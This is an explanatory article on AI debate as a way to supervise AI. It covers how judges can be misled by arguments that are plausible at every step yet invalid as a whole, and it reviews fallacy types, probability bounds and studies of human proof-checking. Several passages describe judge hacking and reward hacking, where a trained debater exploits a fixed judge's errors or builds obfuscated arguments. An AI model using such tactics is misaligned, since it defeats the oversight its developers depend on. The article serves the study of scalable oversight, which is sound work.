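# Arguments with plausible steps and invalid wholes in AI debate

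## Debate as a way to supervise AI, and the judge's task

AI debate is a way to supervise an AI system on questions that the supervisor cannot answer or check alone. Two AI systems, usually copies of one model, argue over the answer, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI in *AI safety via debate*. The debater that wins gets the reward, so over many debates the model learns to argue in whatever way wins. An argument can seem plausible at every step and still fail to establish its conclusion, and if judges accept such arguments, training will produce more of them.

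Methods like debate are needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that score well. This works as long as the people can tell a good output from a bad one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when they cannot, the training teaches the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

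Ordinary requests can put a supervisor in this position. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes asking an AI for a big report on public policy or scientific experimentation, which nobody can grade properly without understanding the science or the implications. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) use the example of medical advice. A language model has learned from more medical research than any one clinician has, but also from a great deal of outdated and debunked research and uninformed social media posts. They ask whether a group with no clinicians could get the model to give only sound advice without consulting the medical literature. Methods that let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a more capable AI system are called scalable oversight. Asking the system to justify its answer does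 not solve the problem, because people may be no better at judging the justification (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*).

Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by considering progressively harder kinds of task. A person can demonstrate some tasks, but can only recognise when others, such as a robot's backflip, are done well. In still harder cases, an answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice unless someone points it out. That objection may have its own flaw, which someone else has to point out, and so on. In a debate, two systems keep pointing out flaws until a person can decide.

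### One debate, from question to reward

Under the 2018 rules, debate is a zero-sum game in which both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit, and then the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.

The proposal's example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead at first. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one of them resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge's sense of having heard enough is a poor signal for stopping. A judge who had forgotten about passports may have thought Bali was obviously right after the opening answers, and one who had never heard of expedited service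 may have thought Alaska was right after Alice's objection.

Alice cannot switch to Hawaii halfway, because that would concede that Bali beat Alaska. The debaters follow one line of argument to its end instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the time of year. A debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's points. Without that rule, a debate would have to cover every branch of the argument. Irving and colleagues suspected that human judges might find the rule unintuitive, and might go on believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent had shown that a less important one was misleading.

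In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models on mathematics problems through debate. The model plays both debaters, writing a solution as Alice and criticising it as Bob. A weaker model then judges the exchange eight times. Alice's reward is r, the share of verdicts in Alice's favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, Alice gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of responses that earned more reward.

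In this set-up, the judge rules on whether Alice's final answer is correct, not whether her reasoning is. The judge stays the same throughout training, so the model has many chances to discover the judge's regular mistakes. Judge hacking means winning the judge's approval by exploiting these mistakes rather than by being right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, use the term for AI systems learning to exploit a human judge's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases.

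A user of the finished system would normally see only its answer, not a debate. People don't have to judge every training debate, since a model can learn to predict their verdicts. Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people to test and improve the rules, told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that a single transcript is evidence for the winner's answer only if the loser was playing reasonably and raising the relevant criticisms.

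### Why one checked step might be enough

The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," as Irving and colleagues put it. A liar has to defend every point the opponent might pick, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. If the assumption is right, two well-trained debaters should end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can, because a lie would lose. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

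A theorem shows which questions debate can settle in an idealised version where the judge is a program instead of a human. The program runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. This is the usual rough standard for a practical computation. Alone, the judge can answer only questions it can compute for itself, the class P. With one adviser who supplies evidence, it can also answer questions in the class NP, where a solution may be hard to find but is quick to verify. With two opposed debaters, and a number of turns that may grow polynomially with the length of the question, it can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation would take exponentially long. One example is working out perfect play in a game of Go with a limit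 on the number of turns.

The theorem requires optimal play. Write H for the judge, q for the question and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on for the statements. Alice wins exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

or in words, when Alice has an opening statement such that, for every reply by Bob, Alice has a further statement, and so on to the end, that brings the judge to a yes.

Irving and colleagues use counting prime numbers to explain how such a limited judge can decide a debate. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She must split her claim into one count for 1 to 8 and another for 9 to 16. The two counts have to add up to seven, so at least one of them is false. Alice says four and three. Bob knows that there are only two primes from 9 to 16, so he challenges the three. Alice splits it into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob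 challenges the two. Alice then claims one prime from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob challenges the last count, and Alice has to name the prime. She says 15. The judge works out that 15 is 3 times 5, and Bob wins. The judge has checked a few small additions and one number, and doubling the range would add only one more round. If Alice had said six and split it truthfully, Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

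The judge learned something about all sixteen numbers by following one branch. This worked because a false total must have at least one false part, and Bob could tell at every turn which half was false. Decomposition means splitting a claim into sub-claims whose answers together settle it. In this example, addition guarantees that the sub-claims settle the claim, but an argument in ordinary prose has no such guarantee.

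Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation made of s elementary logic operations, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million operations. They also proved that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the amount the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input size.

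All of this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never errs on the step in question. Irving and colleagues offer their theorem only as an analogy. Small departures from the ideal judge may matter a good deal. In the mathematical framework of *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), learning through debate is brittle, and a judge who is not fully reliable can reduce accuracy disproportionately. Irving and colleagues also considered a debate of a hundred statements whose judge can follow only three at a time. In theory such debates remain just as powerful, much as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking that the moves are legal and looking at the final score. But they thought people judging under this limit might still do worse.

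### Opponents, and what the judge lacks

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, a comparison without an opponent, to find out what the opponent contributes to debate. A single expert argues for a randomly assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge can question the expert. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case of RLHF, which probably makes it easy for debate to beat, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They also tested open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to argue for, to see how far a weak judge would go along with the AI's own mistakes.

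The opponent's job varies as well. In many experiments, two debaters defend rival answers. In others, one debater proposes an answer and a critic assesses or attacks it, as Bob did with Alice's mathematics. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree with the proposer in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, so the critic is more a checker than an advocate. They also stress that the judge has to treat the critic's objection as a claim to verify. The judge learns very little from the mere fact that the critic disagreed.

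A judge can be weak through lack of information or lack of ability. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge lacked information. The debaters had read the short story that the question was about, while the judge saw only the brief quotations they chose to show, which were marked as verbatim. Irving and colleagues had suggested this kind of design as a stand-in when AI systems were mostly weaker than people, because debaters who could not yet think better than the judge could still know more. A judge who lacks ability sees the whole problem and the whole answer, perhaps a program or a calculation, and still cannot tell whether the answer is right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) calls these two cases information asymmetry and capability asymmetry. Debate has so far helped more consistently where the judge lacked information.

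The difference matters for arguments that are invalid as a whole even though each step looks right. The right quotation can help a judge who is missing a fact, but a judge who has every sentence in view and doesn't notice that together they don't support the conclusion needs some other kind of help.

### Fluency, local plausibility and global validity

Fluency is how easily a text reads. The sentence "Regular exercise strengthens the heart, clears the mind and in time frees the body from its need for sleep" is fluent, but its last clause is absurd. The rhythm might lead a reader to miss this, though anyone who stopped to check the clause would reject it.

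Checking an argument one step at a time does not catch every error. An argument is locally plausible if each step seems acceptable when read with the text just before it. For example, a building project might have twenty stages, each with a 95 per cent chance of finishing on time. Someone might argue that the first stage will probably finish on time, as will the second and each of the others, so the whole project probably will too. Each step seems acceptable, but if the stages are independent, the chance that all twenty finish on time is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

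An argument is globally valid if its premises and steps, taken together, establish the conclusion needed to answer the question. Suppose a project has twenty stages, and good records put the chance of delay at no more than 0.2 per cent for each. The argument "Twenty stages, 0.2 each at most, 4 at most in total, hence 96 or better for the lot" is badly written, but it establishes that the project will probably be on time, without assuming that the stages are independent.

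Logicians use "valid" more narrowly, to describe an argument whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. "All fish can fly; a trout is a fish; so a trout can fly" is valid in this sense. It is not globally valid, because the first premise is false and so the argument establishes nothing about trout. Global validity is closer to what logicians call soundness, which is validity plus true premises. It also requires that the conclusion be the one in dispute, since proving a related claim leaves the question open. But it is less strict than soundness in one way, because strong evidence can be enough to establish a conclusion, whereas the premises of a deductive argument must guarantee it.

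Irving and colleagues describe a failure in their own theory that is much like the building project. Two debaters can settle what a long simulation will produce by repeatedly halving it, as with the primes, until they have narrowed their disagreement to a single step. This works if every step has a fixed outcome. If each step involves chance, a dishonest Alice can choose the random outcomes so that every step is plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. Bob then has no bad step to find. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes the theorem hold again, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game, and they leave the problem open.

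A judge who checks only the individual steps would accept the argument about the twenty stages. The opposing debater can make up for this only if he can find the flaw and the judge can recognise it. In the prime-counting game, Bob can survey the whole argument, which the judge cannot, and lead the judge to the place where it fails. But in an obfuscated argument, which is a large argument for a false conclusion, neither debater can locate the few flawed steps. Even when a debater does find a flaw, exposing it is useless unless the judge recognises it as a flaw, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) observes.

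## How an argument can fail when every step looks right

In the working definition used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, a fallacy is an argument that seems better than it really is. Many fallacies are easy to see once a reader looks at the right sentence. Others are missed by reading one step at a time, because the reader has to compare passages that are far apart, go back to the question, or know of evidence that the text leaves out.

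### Flaws that a step-by-step reading misses

A word can change its meaning between steps. In a stock example, death is the end of life, happiness is the end of life, so death is happiness. "End" means finish in the first premise and purpose in the second. The shift is harder to spot when the steps are far apart, as in a report that calls a ladder "safe" on page 2 because it passed a load test, then concludes on page 30 that a safe ladder needs no warning label.

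Circular support is also easier to miss when the steps that form the circle are far apart. Suppose a debater argues that a firm's accounts are reliable because a trustworthy auditor signed them, that the auditor is trustworthy because the regulator approved her, and that the regulator approved her because the firm's accounts have always been reliable. Each claim has a reason behind it, but the reasons lead back to the first claim, so the argument gives no independent support for any of them.

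Mathematical logic has a precise version of this problem. *Unravelling Cyclic First-Order Arithmetic* (Leigh and Wehr, 2025) studies proof systems in which a branch of a proof may end by pointing back to a statement elsewhere in the same proof. Even if every rule in such a derivation is correct, logicians call it only a "pre-proof", because it may be unsound. To count as a proof, the derivation as a whole must also meet a condition that some variable keeps decreasing by one along every endless path through its cycles. If the conclusion were then false for some number, a reader could trace the error through smaller and smaller numbers forever, which is impossible because whole numbers stop at zero. Checking each rule separately cannot show whether a derivation meets this condition.

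An argument by cases fails if it leaves a case out. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025), which classifies errors in proofs written by AI models, gives the example of dividing functions into those that are always positive, always zero and always negative. The reasoning about each case may be flawless, but the argument doesn't cover functions that are positive in some places and negative in others.

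Experts can overlook a case in a proof for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In one step, Kempe freed a colour for a region by swapping red with yellow along one chain of regions and red with green along another. Either swap is harmless alone, but on some maps other chains cross so that making both swaps turns two neighbouring regions red. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood produced a counterexample to this step in 1890. The theorem is true, so a judge ruling only on Kempe's answer would have been right to accept it.

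An argument can contain premises that contradict each other but appear far apart. A proposal for a bus line might assume a fare of one pound on page 4, where it estimates the number of passengers, and two pounds on page 60, where it estimates the income. Either assumption is reasonable on its own. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) therefore requires the steps of valid reasoning to be individually correct and also consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Checking consistency is much more work, because an argument of 100 statements has 99 pairs of neighbours but 4,950 pairs in all. Even checking every pair is not enough. For example, "Ann is taller than Bob", "Bob is taller than Cal" and "Cal is taller than Ann" cannot all be true, although any two of them can.

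An argument from selected evidence is flawed because of what it leaves out. Suppose a drug worked in three trials out of twelve, and a report describes those three accurately without mentioning the rest. If these were the only trials, they would be a fair reason to think the drug works. A judge can't find the flaw by rereading the report, but an opponent who knows about the other nine trials can mention them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies suppressed evidence, begging the question and false dilemma as fallacies of illegitimate presumption, though it adds that the classification of fallacies is disputed.

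Finally, an argument can be sound but answer a different question. For example, a proof that Calgary isn't the biggest city in Canada doesn't show whether it is the fastest-growing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example for what logicians call *ignoratio elenchi*, or irrelevant conclusion. A judge who has spent an hour checking a proof may well forget to compare its conclusion with the question.

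### One swap worked through

Quantifiers are words such as "every" and "some". Changing their order can turn a true claim into a false one, as in this argument: "Every failure was caught by some monitor, so some monitor catches every failure." Write C(m, f) for "monitor m catches failure f". The premise is

∀f ∃m C(m, f),

or in words, for each failure there is a monitor that catches it. The conclusion is

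∃m ∀f C(m, f),

or in words, there is one monitor that catches all the failures. The premise allows a different monitor for each failure, while the conclusion requires the same monitor every time.

Suppose there have been three failures, and monitor A caught the first, B the second and C the third. The premise that some monitor caught each failure is true, but the conclusion that one monitor caught them all is false. If exactly one of the three monitors catches each failure, there are 3³ = 27 possible arrangements. The premise is true in all of them, but the conclusion is true only in the three where one monitor catches everything. With ten failures, the conclusion is true in three of 59,049 arrangements.

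The reverse inference is valid, because if one monitor catches every failure, then every failure has a monitor that catches it. The swap would also be valid with an extra premise, for example that the monitors can be ranked so that each catches everything the weaker ones catch. The best monitor would then catch every failure. A reader who pictures the monitors as better and worse versions of the same device may assume this premise without noticing.

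In prose, the swap can happen gradually. An engineer might write that a monitor caught every failure last year, that the company therefore has a monitor that catches failures, that this monitor has missed nothing, and that the company can switch off the others. The first claim is true if it means that each failure was caught by some monitor, not necessarily the same one each time. By the time the engineer writes "this monitor", the argument assumes that a single monitor caught them all.

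The original argument has another gap, in the change from "was caught" to "catches". A monitor that caught every past failure might still miss a new kind. The premise may also rest on selected evidence. If engineers learn of a failure only when a monitor reports it, every failure on record will be one that a monitor caught, no matter how many others the monitors missed.

Philosophers have accused famous authors of the same mistake. A university handout, *The Quantifier Shift Fallacy*, finds it in Thomas Aquinas, who argued that because each thing at some time did not exist, at some time nothing existed. Critics of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* say it moves from "every action aims at some good" to "there is one good at which all actions aim". Green (2015) notes in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift* that not everyone is convinced Aristotle did this. After more than two thousand years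 of close reading, people still disagree about whether a short passage contains the error.

### How small doubts add up

An argument can be valid, with premises that are each very probably true, and still give little support to its conclusion. Define the uncertainty U of a claim as the probability that it is false. A theorem associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams puts a limit on the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion:

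U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + … + U(premise n).

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes first established in 1966 that the chance of a valid argument's conclusion being false is never more than the sum of the chances of its premises being false. This is because the conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false, and the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

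If an argument has twenty premises that are each 95 per cent probable, their uncertainties add up to 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the theorem allows the conclusion to be certainly false. For example, in a lottery with twenty tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 95 per cent chance of losing. But "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on up to ticket 20 together imply that no ticket will win, which is false. This is a small version of Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox. Adams and Levine point out that the paradox requires a large number of premises.

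In the lottery, the twenty premises are never all true. The probability that all twenty are true would be about 36 per cent if they were independent, as with the stages of the building project, and 95 per cent if they were always true together or false together. So a judge who knows only that each premise is 95 per cent probable cannot tell whether the chance that they are all true is zero, 95 per cent or something in between. The conclusion might also be true for some other reason, in which case it is more probable than the argument can show.

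The table gives the lowest probability that the theorem guarantees for a conclusion, and the chance that all the premises are true if they are independent.

| Number of premises | Guaranteed, at 95% each | Independent, at 95% each | Guaranteed, at 99% each | Independent, at 99% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 77% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 80% | 82% |
| 100 | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 37% |

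To guarantee that a conclusion is at least 95 per cent probable, an argument with twenty equally probable premises needs each premise to be 99.75 per cent probable. If each is only 95 per cent probable, the argument guarantees nothing about its conclusion, yet a judge who finds a step convincing can hardly tell 95 per cent from 99.75 per cent. An opponent may have the same trouble, and in very large arguments may be unable to say which premise is false.

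If the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs every one of them, there are always circumstances in which the conclusion's uncertainty reaches this bound, exactly equaling the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, study a related effect in several standard forms of inference, where adding premises widens the range of possible probabilities for the conclusion.

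A long argument can still be strong if some of its premises serve as backups for others. Suppose someone concludes that the road is open and at least one of two cars will start. The premises are that the road is open (uncertainty 1/11), that the first car will start (2/11), that the second car will start (2/11) and that the day will be sunny (4/11). These uncertainties add up to 9/11. The weather premise is irrelevant to the conclusion, and dropping it lowers the sum to 5/11.

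A refined version of the theorem gives each premise a weight, which is 1 divided by the number of premises in the smallest group that includes it and whose removal would stop the conclusion from following. The road gets a weight of 1. Each car gets ½, because the conclusion still follows if one car is removed but not if both are. The weather gets 0. The weighted sum is 1/11 + 1/11 + 1/11 = 3/11, or about 27 per cent. If the road and the cars are independent, the true uncertainty is only about 12 per cent.

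Under the rule in the original debate proposal, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in a single point, but not every such flaw refutes the argument. Suppose a debater argues that someone can drive to work because she has two cars. An opponent refutes this by showing that the only road is closed. If the opponent shows only that the first car won't start, the conclusion still stands because she can take the second, although a judge might well count it as a defeat.

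### Mistakes that models make unprompted

Language models produce many of these failures even when nobody has asked them to mislead. In *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), evaluators found circular reasoning and generalizations from a few examples in frontier models' wrong solutions to problems of the kind used in the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the models, which included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, were far weaker than today's. Their wrong solutions typically contained blatantly inaccurate statements, so an expert could have rejected the solutions without considering the argument as a whole. The error categories in *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) are closer to the failures described above, and include missing a case, contradicting a given constraint and reasoning about a narrower or irrelevant problem.

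Another mistake is to keep using a temporary assumption after it no longer applies. Someone may assume in a proof that it will rain, work out that the match would be cancelled, and pages later treat the cancellation as a fact. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) records this error in proofs that models wrote in a formal language, along with proofs that reached a conclusion other than the one required. In the failed proofs of stronger models, the first error was more often one of logic than of syntax, though there were too few failures for detailed statistics. If the pattern holds, better models will make fewer of the mistakes that are easiest to see, and a larger share of their remaining mistakes will be in logic.

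Training that rewards only the final answer may also make the steps look better. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model (half a billion parameters) on grade-school arithmetic problems, rewarding only correct final answers. They then had GPT-4o check the individual steps for errors. On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85 per cent of the trained model's results were free of such errors, compared with none of the original model's. They concluded that training had made the reasoning more coherent locally but had not guaranteed that it was valid.

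The experiment is weaker evidence than it sounds. Samineni and colleagues counted reasoning as coherent only if its answer was right, so the original model's score of zero follows from the definition, and the measure could not identify coherent reasoning that led to a wrong answer. GPT-4o's labels were also only 57.8 per cent accurate on human-annotated responses.

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Experts examined over 1,000 examples and judged more than 300 unfaithful. The most common sign was a skipped step, at 24.36 per cent, followed by selective explanation, at 19.74 per cent. Unfaithful reasoning can still be valid, so these figures are not counts of invalid arguments, but they suggest that models often leave things out of their explanations.

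### Counting sound steps that don't add up to an answer

*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct count of such failures. Its questions require a model to combine facts from several passages, such as which of two films has the director who was born first. In one response, the model correctly found that Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck* and was born in 1926, that Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give* and was born in 1960, and that Jewison was born before Holofcener. It then answered *Please Give* instead of *Moonstruck*.

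Chu and colleagues define three properties of a response. It is locally sound if the evidence and earlier steps support every substantive step, which excludes headings, plans and restatements of the question. It has alignment if the reasoning pursues what the question asks for. It has closure if the claims in the reasoning, taken as true, establish the submitted answer. Each property is scored 1 or 0, and a response is globally sufficient only if it scores 1 on both alignment and closure. The film response is locally sound and aligned, but it lacks closure.

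Local soundness is stricter than local plausibility, because the evidence must support each step, whereas a plausible step only has to seem acceptable. The swap of quantifiers would fail the soundness test because it is an invalid inference. The scoring does not account for accumulated doubt, so a response with twenty steps gets full marks if annotators accept each one as supported, even if each is only 95 per cent probable.

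The researchers began with 1,300 questions from three standard collections and kept the 866 for which the evidence supported one answer and the reference answer matched it. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B each answered every question, giving 2,598 responses. Two people labelled each response independently, and another settled disagreements. The annotators judged the steps and the alignment before they saw the submitted answer, so a wrong answer could not influence those judgements.

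Of the 2,598 responses, 313 were globally insufficient. Every step was sound in 145 of these (46.3 per cent), which made up 7.0 per cent of all locally sound responses. The submitted answer was wrong in 132 of the 145 and happened to be right in the other 13, so a reader who checked every step perfectly and trusted the answer whenever all the steps were sound would have been wrong about one time in sixteen. In 69 of the 145, the reasoning established the correct answer but the model submitted a different one, as with the films. In 51, the model pursued the wrong target, and in the other 25 it stopped before establishing an answer.

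The opposite mismatch was more common. In 371 responses, at least one step was unsound, but the reasoning addressed the question and would have established the submitted answer if its claims were true. Checking only how the parts fit together would have missed all of these.

Chu and colleagues then tested whether automatic checkers could find the failures. Three of them, RAGAS, VeriScore and AlignScore, compare a response with the evidence. The researchers gave an alignment judge only the question and the reasoning, and gave a closure judge the answer as well. They set each checker to wrongly flag no more than 5 per cent of the 1,914 sound responses.

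| Checker | Caught when every step was sound but the whole was insufficient | Caught when a step was unsound |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 11.0% | 40.8% |
| VeriScore | 9.7% | 39.5% |
| AlignScore | 6.2% | 10.9% |
| Alignment judge | 42.1% | 51.8% |
| Closure judge | 42.8% | 13.7% |

The evidence checkers predictably did badly on the 145, since the evidence supported every step. The two dedicated judges did about four times as well as the best checker, but each still missed more than half of the 145. The alignment judge found about 61 of them and wrongly flagged up to 95 good responses. The two judges tended to find different failures. The alignment judge caught 66.7 per cent of the responses that pursued the wrong target, and the closure judge caught 56.5 per cent of those that established one answer and submitted another. Using both would catch more failures but could produce up to twice as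 many false alarms. Chu and colleagues built a training method, E-Closure, around the same three properties.

Small models made all of these errors unprompted, and were not trying to persuade anyone. The two Qwen models also answered with their extended reasoning mode switched off. A debater trying to win with *Please Give* would not first establish that the answer was *Moonstruck*. It would have to put the flaw somewhere less obvious, so the 46.3 per cent figure cannot be used to estimate how often such arguments would appear in debates, or how well these checkers would find them there.

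## How human judges check arguments

A person judging a debate has to check the steps of each argument and decide whether together they establish the conclusion. Psychologists and education researchers have studied how people do this for decades, mostly with single arguments and no opposing debater. They have used syllogisms and mathematical proofs to test whether readers notice that an argument fails as a whole. Most newer experiments with AI-written text test whether wording and presentation sway people, which is a separate weakness.

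### Easy reading and believable conclusions

People are more inclined to believe a statement that is easy to read. Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that stood out well or poorly against the background. People called the faint statements true about half the time, as they would if guessing, and the clear ones more often. A common explanation is that familiar things are easy to process, so readers take an easy statement to be familiar and therefore true. In a debate, this would favour whoever writes more clearly, whatever they are arguing for.

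Printing debates in a hard-to-read typeface would probably not produce better judges, even if easy reading makes people careless. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues reported in 2007 that people solved reasoning problems more accurately when the text was hard to read, perhaps because the difficulty made them more careful. Thompson and colleagues (2013) explain in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* that other researchers had trouble replicating this. Alter's group replied that the critics had misunderstood what accuracy meant on these tasks. The critics disagreed, and also argued that their problems were easy enough for extra care to help. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) then pooled the best-known of the original experiments with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect.

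Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. "All cats are animals, and some animals are pets, so some cats are pets" sounds fine, but it is invalid, because an argument of the same form leads from true premises to the false conclusion that some cats are fish: "All cats are animals, and some animals are fish, so some cats are fish." Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave people two-premise arguments like these, called syllogisms, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The table shows the share of conclusions that people accepted.

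| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, whether or not they believed the conclusion. But they accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

This result concerns whether a very short argument is valid as a whole. Both premises about cats and pets are true, so a reader who checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong. The error is in how they combine, and people tend to look for it only when they dislike the conclusion.

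Belief bias is easier to justify in a debate judge than in the people in this experiment, who had to say only whether the conclusion followed. A judge deciding which answer is correct should consider how plausible each answer was to begin with. This stops being useful on the questions for which developers want debate, because the judge's first impression of the answer may be very unreliable.

### How students check a proof

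In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) asked eight American undergraduates to judge four short arguments written by earlier students. Each argument was supposed to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is divisible by 3. The theorem is true, but only one of the arguments proves it. The eight were taking a course on how to write proofs, and their instructor interviewed them one at a time while they read and thought aloud.

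Of the students' 32 initial judgments of the four arguments, 15 were correct, 8 were wrong and 9 were "unsure". After the students discussed and reread the arguments, 26 judgments were correct. The instructor had stopped accepting "unsure" as an answer, but guessing on those nine would have raised the total only to about 19 or 20. The rereading and the questions therefore probably helped, even though the instructor never told the students which arguments were proofs.

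The argument that students found hardest to reject starts from the assumption that n² is a multiple of 3. The next steps are n = 3m and n² = 9m² = 3(3m²). The algebra is correct, but it shows that if n is a multiple of 3 then n² is too, which is the converse of the theorem. On first reading, two students rejected the argument, four accepted it and two were unsure. One student still accepted it at the end and wrote that it was the easiest of the four arguments to understand.

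The students told the interviewer that they went through proofs step by step and made sure that everything followed, but they mostly noticed faulty notation and algebra. In another argument, five of the eight students objected to slips such as n² = 9n², and some of the slips that students took seriously were in passages that did not affect whether the argument worked. Only two students pointed out that an argument proved the converse, and they were the two who had proved the theorem themselves earlier in the interview.

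One student initially said that the argument for the converse looked like a proof. The instructor asked her a few questions, including whether the argument was good enough yet, but didn't point out the flaw. She tried some substitutions, was silent for half a minute, and then said that it wasn't a proof, because it showed something about m and nothing about n.

Selden and Selden classify proving the converse as a structural error, and they conclude that students look for local errors and miss structural ones. But the argument in their example also contains a local error, because n = 3m does not follow from the line before it. A student who had checked every step would have found it. So the students may have failed at the step-by-step checking they described, as well as at comparing the argument with the theorem.

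### How mathematicians check a proof

Eye movements give some idea of what readers attend to without relying on their own accounts. For *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) recorded the eye movements of 18 first-year students and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University as they judged six short arguments on a screen. Four of these were the arguments Selden and Selden had used.

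The students and mathematicians took about the same time overall. The students spent 55 per cent of their time looking at formulae and the mathematicians 45 per cent, so the mathematicians had more time for the words connecting the formulae. The mathematicians moved between lines about 79 times per argument, compared with 53 for the students. Most of the extra moves were between neighbouring lines.

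Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason why each line of a proof follows from the one before. To test this, they took one nine-line argument and counted how often a reader looked back to the previous line and then returned. On average, mathematicians made about 15 more of these looks back where the next line needed a reason than where it didn't, and students made 5 more. Every mathematician rejected this argument, as did just over half of the students. Its flaw is the false claim that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3.

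This is evidence that experts check steps better, but weaker evidence about whether they check the whole argument. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine research mathematicians for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* and identified three ways of deciding that a published proof is right. A mathematician may trust others who have read the proof, go through it line by line, or divide it into large modules and check whether they fit together to prove the theorem. Mejia-Ramos and Weber (2014) then surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading American departments, who largely agreed with the nine. Someone reading in modules should be well placed to notice a missing case or a conclusion that differs from the theorem.

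It is harder to establish whether mathematicians read this way. In *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (Weber, 2008), several of the eight mathematicians observed said that they skim a proof for its structure before going into the details. If so, they should look at the last line early. In the Loughborough recordings, mathematicians first looked at the last line, on average, halfway through their reading time, and Inglis and Alcock found no sign that they had skimmed the proof first. One mathematician told them afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, but her eye movements did not match this.

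Weber and Mejia-Ramos reanalysed the same recordings and concluded that mathematicians often did skim first. In their reply, *Skimming* (2013), Inglis and Alcock allowed that mathematicians might do so only with more complicated proofs. Readers reached the end of a proof halfway through their reading time on average, but this can't settle the question, because the average could be the same if some reached the end almost at once and others only just before they finished. The proofs were also so short that a mathematician could perhaps take in the structure without skimming. Nobody has used such recordings to show how experts read a forty-page argument, which is closer to what a debate judge might face.

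Telling readers to check a proof may not change how they read it. In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) tracked the eye movements of experts and novices under instructions either to check a proof or to understand it, and found negligible differences between the two conditions.

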